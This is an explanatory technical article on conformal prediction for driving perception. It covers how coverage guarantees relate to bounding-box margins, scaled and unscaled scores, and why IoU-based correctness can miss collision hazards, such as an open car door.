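# When conformal prediction sets for perception cover the labelled truth but miss the hazard

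## What does a conformal guarantee about perception promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one, at a rate the designer chooses, such as 90%. It works with any trained model and needs no retraining, which makes it attractive for perception, the part of a vehicle or robot that finds cars, pedestrians or signals in camera images and laser scans. For example, *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applied it to object detectors on three driving datasets. In all such work, "correct" means only that the answer agrees with a label somebody attached to the data beforehand. Whether a vehicle hits something depends on the physical object, which may differ from its label.

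### Detector outputs and ground-truth labels

An object detector takes an image or a lidar scan (a cloud of distance measurements made with laser pulses) and returns a list of objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) gives a general description for images, in which each entry has a bounding box, a probability for every class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Four coordinates give the box's left, top, right and bottom edges. With lidar, the box is usually a cuboid with a position, a size and a heading. The network proposes far more boxes than there are objects. A step called non-maximum suppression deletes near-duplicates, and a threshold on the confidence score removes most of the rest. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, then works from this short list.

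A ground-truth label has the same form as a detection, but it usually comes from a person. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) describes the common practice, in which a company hires ordinary annotators and gives them expert-written guidelines. The guidelines settle questions that the scene leaves open. In the driving dataset nuScenes, the box for a bicycle includes the rider. In the dashcam dataset of *D²-City* (2019), the box covers only the bicycle and the rider gets a separate box as a person, so the same cyclist would have different ground truths in the two datasets. The annotation firm Kognic, in its *Annotation Instructions*, gives the typical rule that the 3D box around a car should exclude the side mirrors. Waymo marks some areas, such as the far side of a highway, as no-label zones. Where something partly hid a pedestrian, the annotators of *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018)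 estimated the person's full extent, so part of the box is a judgement about what the image doesn't show.

Suppose a car is parked at the kerb with its driver's door open into the lane, and annotators follow a guideline to draw the box around the body of the car. The label then ends at the side panel, while the edge of the door is 0.9 m further out.

### How split conformal prediction works

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. It needs a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled examples held out from training. The designer chooses a miscoverage level α, which is the largest acceptable rate of uncovered labels, and a nonconformity score s(x, y), which grows as the model's prediction for input x disagrees more with label y.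 For the parked car, a simple score is how far, in metres, the labelled side of the car lies beyond the predicted side, towards the lane. The score is negative if the predicted box reaches past the label.

The procedure has three steps.

1. Run the model on the n calibration examples and compute the score of each against its label.
2. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
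3. For a new input x, put into the prediction set every candidate label y whose score s(x, y) does not exceed q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1 the rule gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. Say that it comes to 0.20 m. For a new car the prediction set then contains every position of the side panel up to 0.20 m beyond the predicted one, which in practice means a box with a margin of 0.20 m on that side. (Covering all four sides at once takes a further correction.)

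The proof is short. Add the new car's score to the 99 calibration scores. If the hundred cars come in no particular order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. With probability 90/100 its rank is 90 or lower, and then it cannot exceed the 90th smallest calibration score, so the label lies in the set. Writing Y for the label and C(X) for the prediction set, the general result is

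1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1),

where the upper limit needs the scores to be free of ties. The event that the set contains the label, or the rate of that event, is the coverage. The "+1" in the rule makes room for the new example, and it matters when data are few. With nine calibration examples and α = 0.1 the rule picks the largest score. With eight it asks for the ninth smallest of eight, and the only safe set is then the set of all possible labels.

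The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores that are random noise give valid coverage, though the resulting sets are useless. So 90% coverage is not evidence that the score measures anything that matters for driving.

The argument does require exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new one stays the same however they are reordered. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this. The training data can come from a different distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the simplest sufficient condition, that the training data be independent of the calibration data and the test point, so an engineer may train a detector in one country and calibrate it on the roads of another. Exchangeability is harder to justify for video, because the same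 parked car appears in frame after frame. To limit such repetition in a dataset of French railway signals, Andéol, Fel and colleagues took frames from 41 videos and kept at least five seconds between detections (*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, 2023). The assumption may also fail when the vehicle drives in conditions absent from the calibration set, which Ries and colleagues tested by moving between datasets. A weaker guarantee can still hold without exchangeability. In *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022), the lower limit on coverage is 1 − α − η, where η is an extra allowance for error.

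### An average over two kinds of chance

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. A team that calibrates once before deployment has only one calibration set, and its long-run coverage depends on that set and may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage for independent draws and continuous scores. With n = 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, it is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a true coverage of 86% would not be unusual. With 1,000 examples, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and they recommend using roughly that many.

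Because the guarantee averages over new cases, it can hold even when the prediction sets always miss a rare kind of case. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups of people who make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the sets always cover the first group and never the second, coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. Parked cars with an open door are surely rarer than one in ten, so a detector could fail on all of them and still meet its target, even if annotators had drawn every label around the door. A better choice of score cannot close this gap completely, because no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

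### Conformal risk control

Coverage counts a label as either inside the set or not. A box that misses one row of pixels and a box that misses the whole car are the same failure. Conformal risk control, an extension of the method, replaces this yes-or-no count with a loss of the designer's choosing and bounds its average. The loss must have an upper limit B, and it must not increase as the prediction set grows. Let λ be a setting that enlarges the set, such as the width of the margin, and let L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ) be the losses on the calibration examples. The procedure takes the smallest λ for which

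(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new example is then at most α. The added B stands for the worst that the unseen example could do.

With n = 99, α = 0.1 and B = 1, the calibration losses can total at most 9. If the loss is 1 for an uncovered label and 0 otherwise, nine labels may be uncovered, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Ordinary conformal prediction is therefore a special case. If the loss is instead the share of the labelled box that lies outside the predicted one, a total of 9 can mean nine cars missed entirely or ninety cars with a tenth of each box missed. The loss is the same whether that tenth is at the roof or on the side towards the lane, although the difference matters a great deal for a passing vehicle.

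The method also needs some setting of λ at which the loss is small enough. Andéol and colleagues found no such setting for two of their railway signal detectors. Used without fine-tuning, these detectors returned no box on so many images that no margin, however wide, could bring the loss down to 10%.

Conformal risk control gives the designer more freedom, but it also computes the loss from labels. It would bound harm directly only if the calibration data recorded harm, or a quantity that is reliably at least as large.

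### From uncovered labels to harm

Harm depends on facts that appear nowhere in the theorem: where the metal of the car is, whether somebody is about to step out of it, how fast the ego vehicle (the one that carries the perception system) is going and how much room its planner leaves. Take one encounter with a parked car as the unit. In every harmful encounter the prediction set either contained the label or did not, so

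P(harm) = P(harm and Y not covered) + P(harm and Y covered).

The first term cannot be larger than P(Y not covered), which is at most α. Hence

P(harm) ≤ α + P(harm and Y covered).

Conformal prediction bounds the first term but not the second, which is harm despite coverage. The step also requires α and the harm to refer to the same unit. A miscoverage rate per detected box is not a rate per encounter or per journey.

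The open door shows how the second term arises. The predicted side of the car is 0.10 m inside the labelled side. Expanding the box by the 0.20 m margin puts its side 0.10 m outside the label, so the label is covered. The planner keeps the ego vehicle 0.50 m from the enlarged box, and therefore 0.60 m from the body of the parked car. The door extends 0.90 m from the body, so the vehicle hits it, even though the encounter counts as a coverage success.

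Here the label omitted the attribute that mattered, but the same collision can happen in other ways. The label may include the door, but if the score measures overlap, a predicted box without the door may still overlap the label enough to count as agreement. Or the detector may return no box for the car, and the counting rule skips it. Andéol and colleagues state that their guarantee for individual boxes applies only to signals that the detector found. The label may also be wrong, with the box drawn as if the open door were closed. A door caused a labelling error in *DriveTrack* (2023), which generates labels for tracked points on the assumption that objects are rigid. The points on a parked van's sliding door stayed in open space after the door had closed.

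Better labels alone do not prevent the collision. Suppose two of the 99 calibration cars have an open door, and annotators now draw the boxes to include the door while the detector still finds only the body. The scores for those two cars rise to about 1 m. The rule still takes the 90th smallest score, which is at most the 92nd smallest of the old ones, so the margin hardly changes and the vehicle follows much the same path into the door. The collision now belongs to the first term, however, where α limits it. To change the path, the designer could lower α to 0.02. The rule would then select the 98th smallest score, which belongs to one of the two cars with open doors, and every parked car would get a margin of about a metre, which may leave no room to drive on a narrow street.

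The bound is also loose in the other direction, because most uncovered labels do no harm. If a box stops 0.25 m short of a car behind a crash barrier, a 0.20 m margin leaves the label uncovered, but no harm results. In an invented example, 10,000 of 100,000 encounters have uncovered labels. Five of these end in contact, as do 20 of the other 90,000. The rate of harm is 0.025%, far below the 10% that α allows for the first term alone, but four fifths of the contacts happen when the label is covered, and that term has no bound. A smaller α would widen the margins and might happen to prevent some of those 20 contacts. It might also move one of the five into the covered group, if the wider box contained the label but still stopped short of the door. Wide boxes can also make the vehicle brake hard for empty space, which is itself dangerous.

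Work that tries to connect the two quantities formally has the same gap. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) feeds the output of a conformal perception component to a shield, a filter that blocks actions whose computed chance of leading to an unsafe state is too high. The perception component has a probabilistic guarantee, but the paper leaves a safety guarantee for the combined system, even a local one for a single state, to future work.

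## Which errors does a bounding-box margin guard against?

The parked car in the first example needed a margin on one side only. An image detector's box can stop short of the label on any of its four sides, so a guarantee for the whole box needs a score that accounts for all four. De Grancey, Adam and colleagues introduced this method for pedestrian detection in *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2022). They count a label as covered when the enlarged box contains all of it.

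### Scores for four sides

Let x run from left to right across the image and y from top to bottom. The labelled box has its left, top, right and bottom edges at x₁, y₁, x₂ and y₂, and a hat marks the predicted values. The additive score is a list of four numbers in pixels:

(x̂₁ − x₁, ŷ₁ − y₁, x₂ − x̂₂, y₂ − ŷ₂).

Each number is positive when the label extends beyond the predicted box on that side. The multiplicative score expresses the same errors as fractions of the predicted width ŵ and height ĥ:

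((x̂₁ − x₁)/ŵ, (ŷ₁ − y₁)/ĥ, (x₂ − x̂₂)/ŵ, (y₂ − ŷ₂)/ĥ).

Both versions need a separate threshold for each side. If every side had a miscoverage level of 0.1, each could fail on a different tenth of the boxes, and up to 40% of the boxes could have a side that stops short. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for several simultaneous tests, therefore allows each side only α/4. The threshold for the left side, q_left, is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α/4)⌉-th smallest of the n left-side scores, and likewise for the others. The chance that at least one side fails is then at most 4 × α/4 = α. With the additive score the enlarged box is

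(x̂₁ − q_left, ŷ₁ − q_top, x̂₂ + q_right, ŷ₂ + q_bottom),

and with the multiplicative score each horizontal threshold is first multiplied by ŵ and each vertical one by ĥ. For α = 0.1 every side gets 0.025, which requires at least 39 calibration boxes. With 999 boxes the rule takes the 975th smallest score on each side.

This is often more cautious than necessary, because errors tend to come together. A blurred pedestrian may have all four edges in the wrong place. In the extreme case, where the same boxes fail on every side, only 2.5% of boxes are uncovered instead of the permitted 10%. Andéol and colleagues therefore reduced the four numbers to the largest one. Their max-additive score is

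s = max(x̂₁ − x₁, ŷ₁ − y₁, x₂ − x̂₂, y₂ − ŷ₂),

and the max-multiplicative score is

s = max((x̂₁ − x₁)/ŵ, (ŷ₁ − y₁)/ĥ, (x₂ − x̂₂)/ŵ, (y₂ − ŷ₂)/ĥ).

A single threshold q, computed with the full α, is now enough. In the first case, every side gets a margin of q pixels; in the second, the left and right sides get q·ŵ and the top and bottom get q·ĥ. For one of the railway signal detectors, switching from the additive to the max-additive score lowered coverage from 96% to 92%, closer to the 90% target, and reduced the average stretch of the boxes from 1.88 to 1.53, where 1 means no growth.

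The drawback of the max-additive version is that the side with the largest errors sets the margin for all four. Suppose a detector tends to cut pedestrians off at the feet, with errors ranging evenly from 0 to 40 pixels at the bottom edge and always below 5 elsewhere. With 999 calibration boxes, the Bonferroni version gives a margin of about 39 pixels at the bottom and less than 5 on the other sides. The max-additive version gives about 36 pixels on every side, far more than the other three need. Real detectors also err more on some sides than others. On the railway signals, the boxes seemed to need larger corrections at the top and on the right.

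Two other methods keep separate margins for the sides while using the correlation between their errors. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) replace each score with its rank among the calibration scores for the same side. They take the highest rank for each box, compute the threshold from these ranks and convert it back into a margin for every side. Their intervals were substantially tighter than with Bonferroni. In *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, Cyusa Mukama (2024) models the dependence between the sides with a copula, a function that links several distributions, and lists robustness to differences in scale between the coordinates as an advantage.

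Although the Bonferroni version is known for being cautious, it is useful for collision avoidance because the four shares of α need not be equal, as long as they add up to α. When a vehicle passes a pedestrian, the left and right edges of the box matter far more than the top of the head. The designer could allow 0.01 each for the left and right edges and 0.04 each for the top and bottom, and the whole box would still have 90% coverage.

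### Boxes that are too large

All four of these scores are signed, like the one for the parked car, so they penalise a box for stopping short of the label but never for extending past it. If the predicted right edge is at pixel 400 and the label ends at 390, the right-hand score is −10, which counts as better than the 0 for an exact match. A box that fills the whole image has no positive scores.

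The margin can also be negative, which shrinks the predicted box. Suppose a detector learned from labels that include the side mirrors of cars, but the calibration labels follow the more common rule and leave them out. On near cars the mirror takes up the outer 20 pixels, so most side scores are around −20. If the threshold comes out at −12, the procedure moves each side of the predicted box inwards by 12 pixels. The box still contains the label at the promised rate, but it is less safe than the detector's original box because it now leaves out more than half of the mirror. Setting negative thresholds to zero prevents this and can only raise coverage.

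Timans and colleagues mainly use absolute errors instead, |ĉ − c| for each coordinate c, and so do Ries and colleagues. This gives an interval around every edge, and so an outer and an inner box. Timans and colleagues suggest that a vehicle avoid the outer box, while a robot arm could treat the inner box as a reliable zone for grasping. If only the outer box matters, absolute errors make the margin larger than necessary. For an edge whose errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, 90% coverage requires a margin of 6.4 pixels with the signed score and 8.2 with the absolute score, because the absolute score also counts boxes that were too large.

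### From pixels to metres

A planner uses distances in metres to steer around objects, but all these margins are in pixels or fractions of a box. In a simple camera model, an object W metres wide, facing the camera at a distance of Z metres, has an image f·W/Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels, so a margin of m pixels corresponds to m·Z/f metres at the object. This example compares an additive margin of 12 pixels with a multiplicative margin of 20% of the box width on each side, assuming that f = 1,000 and the predicted width is correct.

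| Object | Width in the image | 12-pixel margin | 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 0.5 m wide, at 10 m | 50 pixels | 0.12 m | 0.10 m |
| Pedestrian, 0.5 m wide, at 50 m | 10 pixels | 0.60 m | 0.10 m |
| Bus, 2.5 m wide, at 10 m | 250 pixels | 0.12 m | 0.50 m |
| Bus, 2.5 m wide, at 50 m | 50 pixels | 0.60 m | 0.50 m |

The additive margin shrinks as the vehicle approaches. At 10 m/s, a vehicle 50 m from the pedestrian is five seconds away, and the margin is 0.60 m on each side. When the vehicle is one second away, the margin is 0.12 m. The multiplicative margin stays the same in metres throughout the approach, but it depends on the object's width, which has little to do with how much room the object needs. A pedestrian gets a fifth of the margin a bus gets, even though a pedestrian can move sideways faster.

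Another weakness of the multiplicative margin is that it scales with the predicted width, so it is smallest when the detector has missed most of the object. If the detector finds only the left half of the pedestrian at 10 m, the box is 25 pixels wide and the 20% margin is 5 pixels, or 0.05 m. This error gets a high score in calibration (25 missing pixels divided by 25 gives 1.0), but if such errors are as rare as the open doors, they hardly move the threshold.

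De Grancey and colleagues, however, preferred additive margins for pedestrians. Andéol and colleagues report that this was because pedestrians close to the camera have large boxes, which would make multiplicative margins too large to be operationally useful. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall, standing 2 m from the camera, would fill 250 by 850 pixels. A 20% margin adds 50 pixels each on the left and right and 170 each at the top and bottom, which may not fit in the image. In metres, each side margin is still only 0.10 m. The objection is therefore strong if the next component works on the image, such as a second network that examines the region inside the box, and much weaker if it is a planner that works in metres. Andéol and colleagues think one cannot generally choose between the two scores in advance.

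### Distance from the camera

Neither margin bounds the error in distance, because a camera image shows the direction in which an edge lies but not how far away it is. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide at 10 m and an object 1 m wide at 20 m both span 50 pixels. More generally, if every object in a scene were twice as large and twice as far away, the image and every box, label and score would be the same, so no function of the boxes alone could distinguish the two scenes.

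Suppose the detector's box for a pedestrian matches the label exactly, so all four scores are zero. The planner gets the distance from another component, which estimates 14 m when the true distance is 10 m. The vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. With an estimate of 14 m, the planner can delay braking for another 4 m, which leaves only 6 m. The vehicle hits the pedestrian, and a wider margin around the box would not have changed the distance estimate.

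Systems that compute distance from the bottom edge of the box, assuming a flat road, are a partial exception. With the camera 1.5 m above the ground and f = 1,000, a point on the road at distance Z appears 1,500/Z pixels below the horizon, which is 150 pixels at 10 m and 30 pixels at 50 m. Lowering the bottom edge by 12 pixels reduces the estimate from 10 m to 9.3 m, or from 50 m to 35.7 m, so the margin does make the distance estimate more cautious. But the calculation depends on a level road, a camera that does not pitch when the vehicle brakes, and a label whose bottom edge is where the feet touch the ground. If a parked car hides the feet, the annotator has to guess where that edge is.

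The more direct solution is to calibrate boxes that include distance. Timans and colleagues point out that their method extends to any number of coordinates, including those of 3D boxes. With lidar cuboids, the margin is in metres and the face nearest the vehicle has its own score. A Bonferroni correction across the six faces gives each an error rate of α/6, which requires at least 59 calibration boxes at α = 0.1.

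### One threshold for near and distant objects

An additive threshold is computed from all calibration objects together, so the errors on one group determine the margin for another. For example, a calibration set might contain 800 cars at 50 m and 199 cars at 10 m, each 1.8 m wide. If the detector's errors are spread evenly from 0 to 0.40 m at both distances, they range from 0 to 8 pixels for the distant cars and 0 to 40 pixels for the near ones. With α = 0.1, the max-additive threshold is the 900th smallest of the 999 scores. The 800 distant cars all score below it, so it is the 100th smallest score among the near cars, which is about 20 pixels.

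Each distant car now gets a margin of 1.00 m, although 0.40 m would always have been enough. The near cars get 0.20 m, which leaves half of them uncovered. Overall coverage is the promised 90%, but all the failures are at 10 m, where the vehicle has the least time to react. The multiplicative score would solve the problem in this example because the largest error is about 22% of the car's width at either distance. Its threshold of about 20% gives both groups a margin of 0.36 m and coverage of about 90%. It would cause problems in a mixture of pedestrians and buses, though, if the detector's errors in metres did not grow with object width. Separate thresholds for each class are one solution.

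Timans and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On BDD100k, a large dataset of American dashcam images, they divided boxes by area in the image into small (up to 32 × 32 pixels), medium and large (above 96 × 96 pixels). Margins of fixed width met the 90% target overall and within each class. They were often wide enough for small objects, but coverage of large objects fell significantly below the target. With the focal length used above, a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high is "large" when it is closer than about 17 m. For cars at least, a shortfall in coverage of large boxes therefore mostly affects nearby ones.

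To adapt the margin to each prediction, one can divide the error by an estimate of how uncertain the detector is. The scaled score is

s = |ĉ − c| / σ̂(x),

where σ̂(x) is the estimated uncertainty for input x, and the margin on a new box is q·σ̂(x). Timans and colleagues took σ̂ from an ensemble, a group of detectors that process the same image, and measured how far their predicted coordinates spread. As an alternative they trained additional outputs to predict a lower limit L(x) and an upper limit U(x) for each coordinate and used the score max(L(x) − c, c − U(x)), so that calibration only has to widen or narrow this interval by a constant. Both methods raised coverage for large objects and balanced it better across sizes, the ensemble especially. In exchange, the average interval was slightly wider and coverage of small objects fell somewhat. Timans and colleagues call the better balance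 a purely empirical benefit, because their guarantee holds for each class and not for each size.

A scaled margin also has no minimum. With q = 2, an uncertainty of 10 pixels gives a margin of 20, and an uncertainty of 2 pixels gives a margin of 4. If the detector reports an uncertainty of 2 pixels but its box is off by 12, the scaled margin doesn't cover the label, whereas a fixed margin of 12 pixels would. The open car door could produce this error, since the side panel behind it may be sharp in the image and the detector may report little uncertainty about the panel's position. A designer concerned about such cases can set a lower limit on σ̂ before calibrating, and the guarantee still holds.

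### The 2026 comparison of scaled and unscaled margins

Ries and colleagues compared the two approaches more systematically. Their detector, EfficientDet-d0, used loss attenuation to learn to predict a variance alongside each box coordinate. This takes one pass through one network, so it needs much less computation than an ensemble. They trained one model on the driving dataset KITTI and another on BDD, and also tested the BDD model on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They split the test predictions (1,589 for KITTI, 37,189 for BDD and 4,931 for CODA) at random 100 times into 80% for calibration and 20% for evaluation. As described, the CODA test uses CODA data for both calibration and evaluation, so the domain changes between training and calibration. It therefore tests a weakened detector more than a broken exchangeability assumption.

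Besides coverage, they reported two measures of how tight the boxes were. The first, intersection over union (IoU), is the area shared by the enlarged outer box and the labelled box, divided by the total area they cover. The second, the interval score, is the sum of the interval widths plus a penalty of 2/α for every pixel by which a labelled edge lies outside its interval. Lower scores are better. At α = 0.1, one pixel outside adds as much to the score as 20 pixels of width. The table gives the results for unscaled margins and for margins scaled with the raw uncertainty estimates.

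| Dataset | Coverage, unscaled / scaled | IoU, unscaled / scaled | Interval score, change with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% / 72% | 75.0% / 80.4% | −18.4% |
| BDD | 74% / 72% | 43.2% / 46.2% | −8.2% |
| CODA | 72% / 70% | 44.8% / 50.6% | −11.1% |

In this study, α = 0.1 applies to each of the box's four coordinates, so the guaranteed coverage for the whole box is only 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60%, which the 75% coverage meets. A 90% guarantee for the whole box would have required α = 0.025.

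Scaling makes the boxes tighter and keeps coverage above the guaranteed 60%, but it raises the share of uncovered boxes on KITTI from 25% with unscaled margins to 28%. Some of the gain in tightness presumably comes from this loss of coverage. Ries and colleagues' conclusion that scaling does not sacrifice coverage is therefore correct only relative to the guarantee. Correcting the uncertainty estimates after training, separately for each coordinate and class, improved the interval score further but lowered coverage by about another percentage point.

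A second experiment on KITTI gives a cleaner comparison because both kinds of margin covered 88% of the boxes, at α = 0.05 per coordinate. The procedure first built a set of possible classes for each object, then used the widest margin that any of them required. Scaling raised the IoU from 59.0% to 70.2% and lowered the interval score by 39%. This is good evidence that the learned uncertainty carries some information about where the detector's errors are large.

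It is harder to tell how much scaling helps a vehicle. The interval score is measured in pixels, so a 20-pixel error counts the same at 10 m, where it is 0.20 m, as at 50 m, where it is 1.00 m. The score also treats an edge that lies too far in the same as one too far out. Ries and colleagues report averages over all boxes, with no breakdown by distance or side, so their results don't show whether scaling improved coverage of near objects, as it did for large ones in the tests by Timans and colleagues.

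## Why can a box with high overlap still be dangerous?

Ries and colleagues used intersection over union to measure how tight their boxes were, but researchers use it far more often to decide whether a detection counts as correct. In symbols, with P for the predicted box and G for the labelled one, it is

IoU(P, G) = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|,

where the bars stand for area, or for volume if the boxes are 3D. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, give 0.5 for the Pascal VOC benchmark and 0.7 for KITTI as typical minimum values for a correct detection. An obvious nonconformity score is s = 1 − IoU. It puts the errors on all sides into one number, and so it loses the information about which side is wrong.

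### Direction and length

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car from behind. The car is 4.5 m long. If the predicted box has the right size but sits 0.5 m too far away, the predicted and true boxes, seen from above, share 4.0 m of length and together span 5.0 m, so the IoU is 0.80. A box that sits 0.5 m too near has the same IoU. When the box is too far away, the car's rear bumper sticks out of it towards the ego vehicle, whereas a box that is too near makes the planner stop half a metre early.

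A high IoU does limit how much of the near end can be missing, but not very tightly. Call the length of the labelled box L and its width W, and suppose the predicted box leaves out a strip of depth a at the near end. The boxes can then share at most (L − a)·W, and together they cover at least L·W. Hence

IoU ≤ (L − a)/L = 1 − a/L,

and an IoU of at least t guarantees only that a ≤ L(1 − t). A predicted box that matches the label everywhere except for the missing strip reaches this limit. At t = 0.7 the near-side shortfall can be 1.35 m for the car and 4.8 m for a truck 16 m long.

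These two errors have the same IoU but very different consequences. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and aims to stop 2 m short of the predicted box. Behind the car, it stops with 0.65 m to spare. Behind the truck, the planned stopping point is 2.8 m past the real tail, so unless a later frame corrects the box, the ego vehicle hits the truck at 5.3 m/s (19 km/h).

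The same bound applies sideways, with width in place of length. At an IoU of 0.7, a car 1.8 m wide can stick out of its box by 0.54 m on the lane side, which is more than the 0.50 m that the planner left beside the parked car in the first example.

The score can be too strict for small objects. If a pedestrian is 0.5 m deep and the box sits 0.4 m too near, the IoU is 0.11 and the score is 0.89. This error makes the vehicle only slightly more cautious, but calibration would treat it as a far worse failure than the box that misses 4.8 m of the truck, which scores 0.30.

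### What 1 − IoU does in a conformal procedure

With this score, the prediction set contains every box whose IoU with the predicted one is at least 1 − q. If q = 0.3 and the predicted car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the set includes boxes that extend up to 1.93 m beyond it at either end or 0.77 m on either side. A planner that avoids every box in the set also avoids the labelled box whenever the set contains it. But the planner must then treat the car as roughly 8.4 m long and 3.3 m wide, which fills most of a lane.

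The danger arises when the planner keeps the original box and the designer takes "IoU of at least 0.7 in 90% of cases" as evidence that the box is safe to steer by. A box that leaves out 4.8 m of the truck still counts as covered, so the collision is harm despite coverage.

Conformal risk control needs a loss that never rises as the box grows, so it cannot use 1 − IoU to choose a margin. If a predicted car box is perfect, adding 0.5 m on every side lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.53, which raises the loss from 0 to 0.47.

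### Support distance error

In *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021) found that mean IoU was almost the same whether or not a detector's errors changed the result of a collision check. They ran PV-RCNN, a strong lidar detector, on recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. They enlarged the ego vehicle's box by 80% and counted any object that overlapped it as a collision. They did this check once with each object's real shape, approximated from all the lidar points that fell on it during the recording, and once with the detector's box. Mean IoU was 0.903 where both checks showed a collision and 0.904 where only one did, meaning that the detector's box had led to either a missed collision or a false one.

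Their alternative is the support distance error (SDE), which uses two distances. The longitudinal one runs from the nearest point of the object to a line through the ego vehicle's centre, at right angles to its heading. The lateral one runs from the nearest point to the line along the heading. In each direction,

SDE = distance to the true surface − distance to the predicted surface.

A negative SDE means part of the object lies outside the prediction, and a positive SDE means the prediction extends past the object towards the vehicle. The car box that was 0.5 m too far away has a longitudinal SDE of −0.5 m, and the one that was 0.5 m too near has +0.5 m.

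In the collision test, the mean SDE was 0.114 m where the two versions agreed and 0.162 m where they did not, so SDE captured a difference that IoU missed. The test design favoured SDE somewhat, because SDE and the collision test both treated the same lidar points as the true shape, while IoU compared the prediction with the labelled box.

The choice of measure also changed which detector scored higher. Deng and colleagues compared detectors by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. When they required an IoU of 0.7 for a correct detection, PV-RCNN scored 0.797 and PointPillars, an older and simpler detector, scored 0.720. When they instead required an SDE below 20 cm and gave near objects more weight, PointPillars scored 0.817 and PV-RCNN 0.808.

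The default SDE is the larger of the two absolute values, so it drops the sign again and gives 0.5 m for both car boxes. It also depends only on the nearest point. A truck that straddles the heading line has a lateral distance of zero, and so does a predicted box half as wide that also crosses the line. The lateral SDE would be zero, but the error in width would matter if the vehicle tried to steer around the truck.

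### Counting only the uncovered part

Another way to stop penalising caution is to divide by the labelled area alone. This gives intersection over ground truth:

IoGT(P, G) = |P ∩ G| / |G|.

One minus IoGT is the share of the labelled box that lies outside the predicted one, the loss used in the earlier example of conformal risk control. It never rises as the predicted box grows, so it meets the condition for conformal risk control, which 1 − IoU does not. But like IoU, IoGT doesn't show the direction of an error. The car box that is 0.5 m off has an IoGT of 0.89 whether it is too near or too far, and a minimum IoGT of t still allows a near-side shortfall of L(1 − t). Volk and colleagues scale IoU by a factor based on the same ratio and penalise errors on near objects more heavily, but their score still doesn't distinguish near-side errors from far-side ones.

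Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, accept a detection in a camera image if it covers at least 80% of the labelled box (IoGT ≥ 0.8), whatever its class. They argue that one large box around two people standing close together is enough to avoid hitting either. The rule therefore tolerates merged boxes, oversized boxes and wrong classes. It also lets up to a fifth of the object go uncovered. On a bus 2.5 m wide, that could be a 0.5 m strip along the side the vehicle is about to pass. Because the rule compares boxes in the image, it does not check distance.

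The ranking by risk is the more useful part of their method. For each labelled object, they look ahead for as long as the ego vehicle needs to stop, which is about 1.5 s at 10 m/s if it brakes at 7.5 m/s² and computing takes 0.1 s. An object is an imminent risk if it and the ego vehicle would collide within that time at constant velocity. It is a potential risk if they could collide within that time when either can accelerate as hard as possible in any direction. The metric reports recall, the share of objects that the detector found, separately for each rank.

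In 24 sequences from the Waymo dataset, Bansal and colleagues counted 27,973 labelled objects, of which 952 were potential risks and none were imminent risks. The potential risks made up 3.4% of the total, so a detector could miss every one and still have an overall recall of 96.6%. A 90% coverage guarantee over all the objects would permit the same failure. A designer could instead calibrate on the 952 alone, although exchangeability is doubtful for successive frames from only 24 drives.

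### Measures that depend on the ego vehicle's position

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, start from a requirement in two parts. Seen from the ego vehicle, the prediction must cover the whole labelled object, and it must not be farther away than the label. They later developed this into the uncompromising spatial constraints (USC), which consist of three checks:

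- In the camera view, the predicted box contains the labelled one.
- From above, the closest point of the predicted box is no farther from the vehicle than that of the labelled box.
- From above, the sides of the two boxes that face the vehicle do not cross.

The two checks from above are needed because the camera view does not fix the distance. If all three checks succeed, there is no near-side shortfall. For comparing detectors there is also a graded version,

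USC = IoGT × ADR,

with IoGT taken in the camera view. ADR, the average distance ratio, is the geometric mean of min(1, d_G/d_P) over three points: the closest point of the box and its outermost visible corners on the left and right. Here d_G and d_P are the distances to the point on the labelled and predicted boxes. (*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, a 2026 paper by the same group, prints max instead of min, but its description of a ratio that levels off at 1 when the prediction is near enough requires min.)

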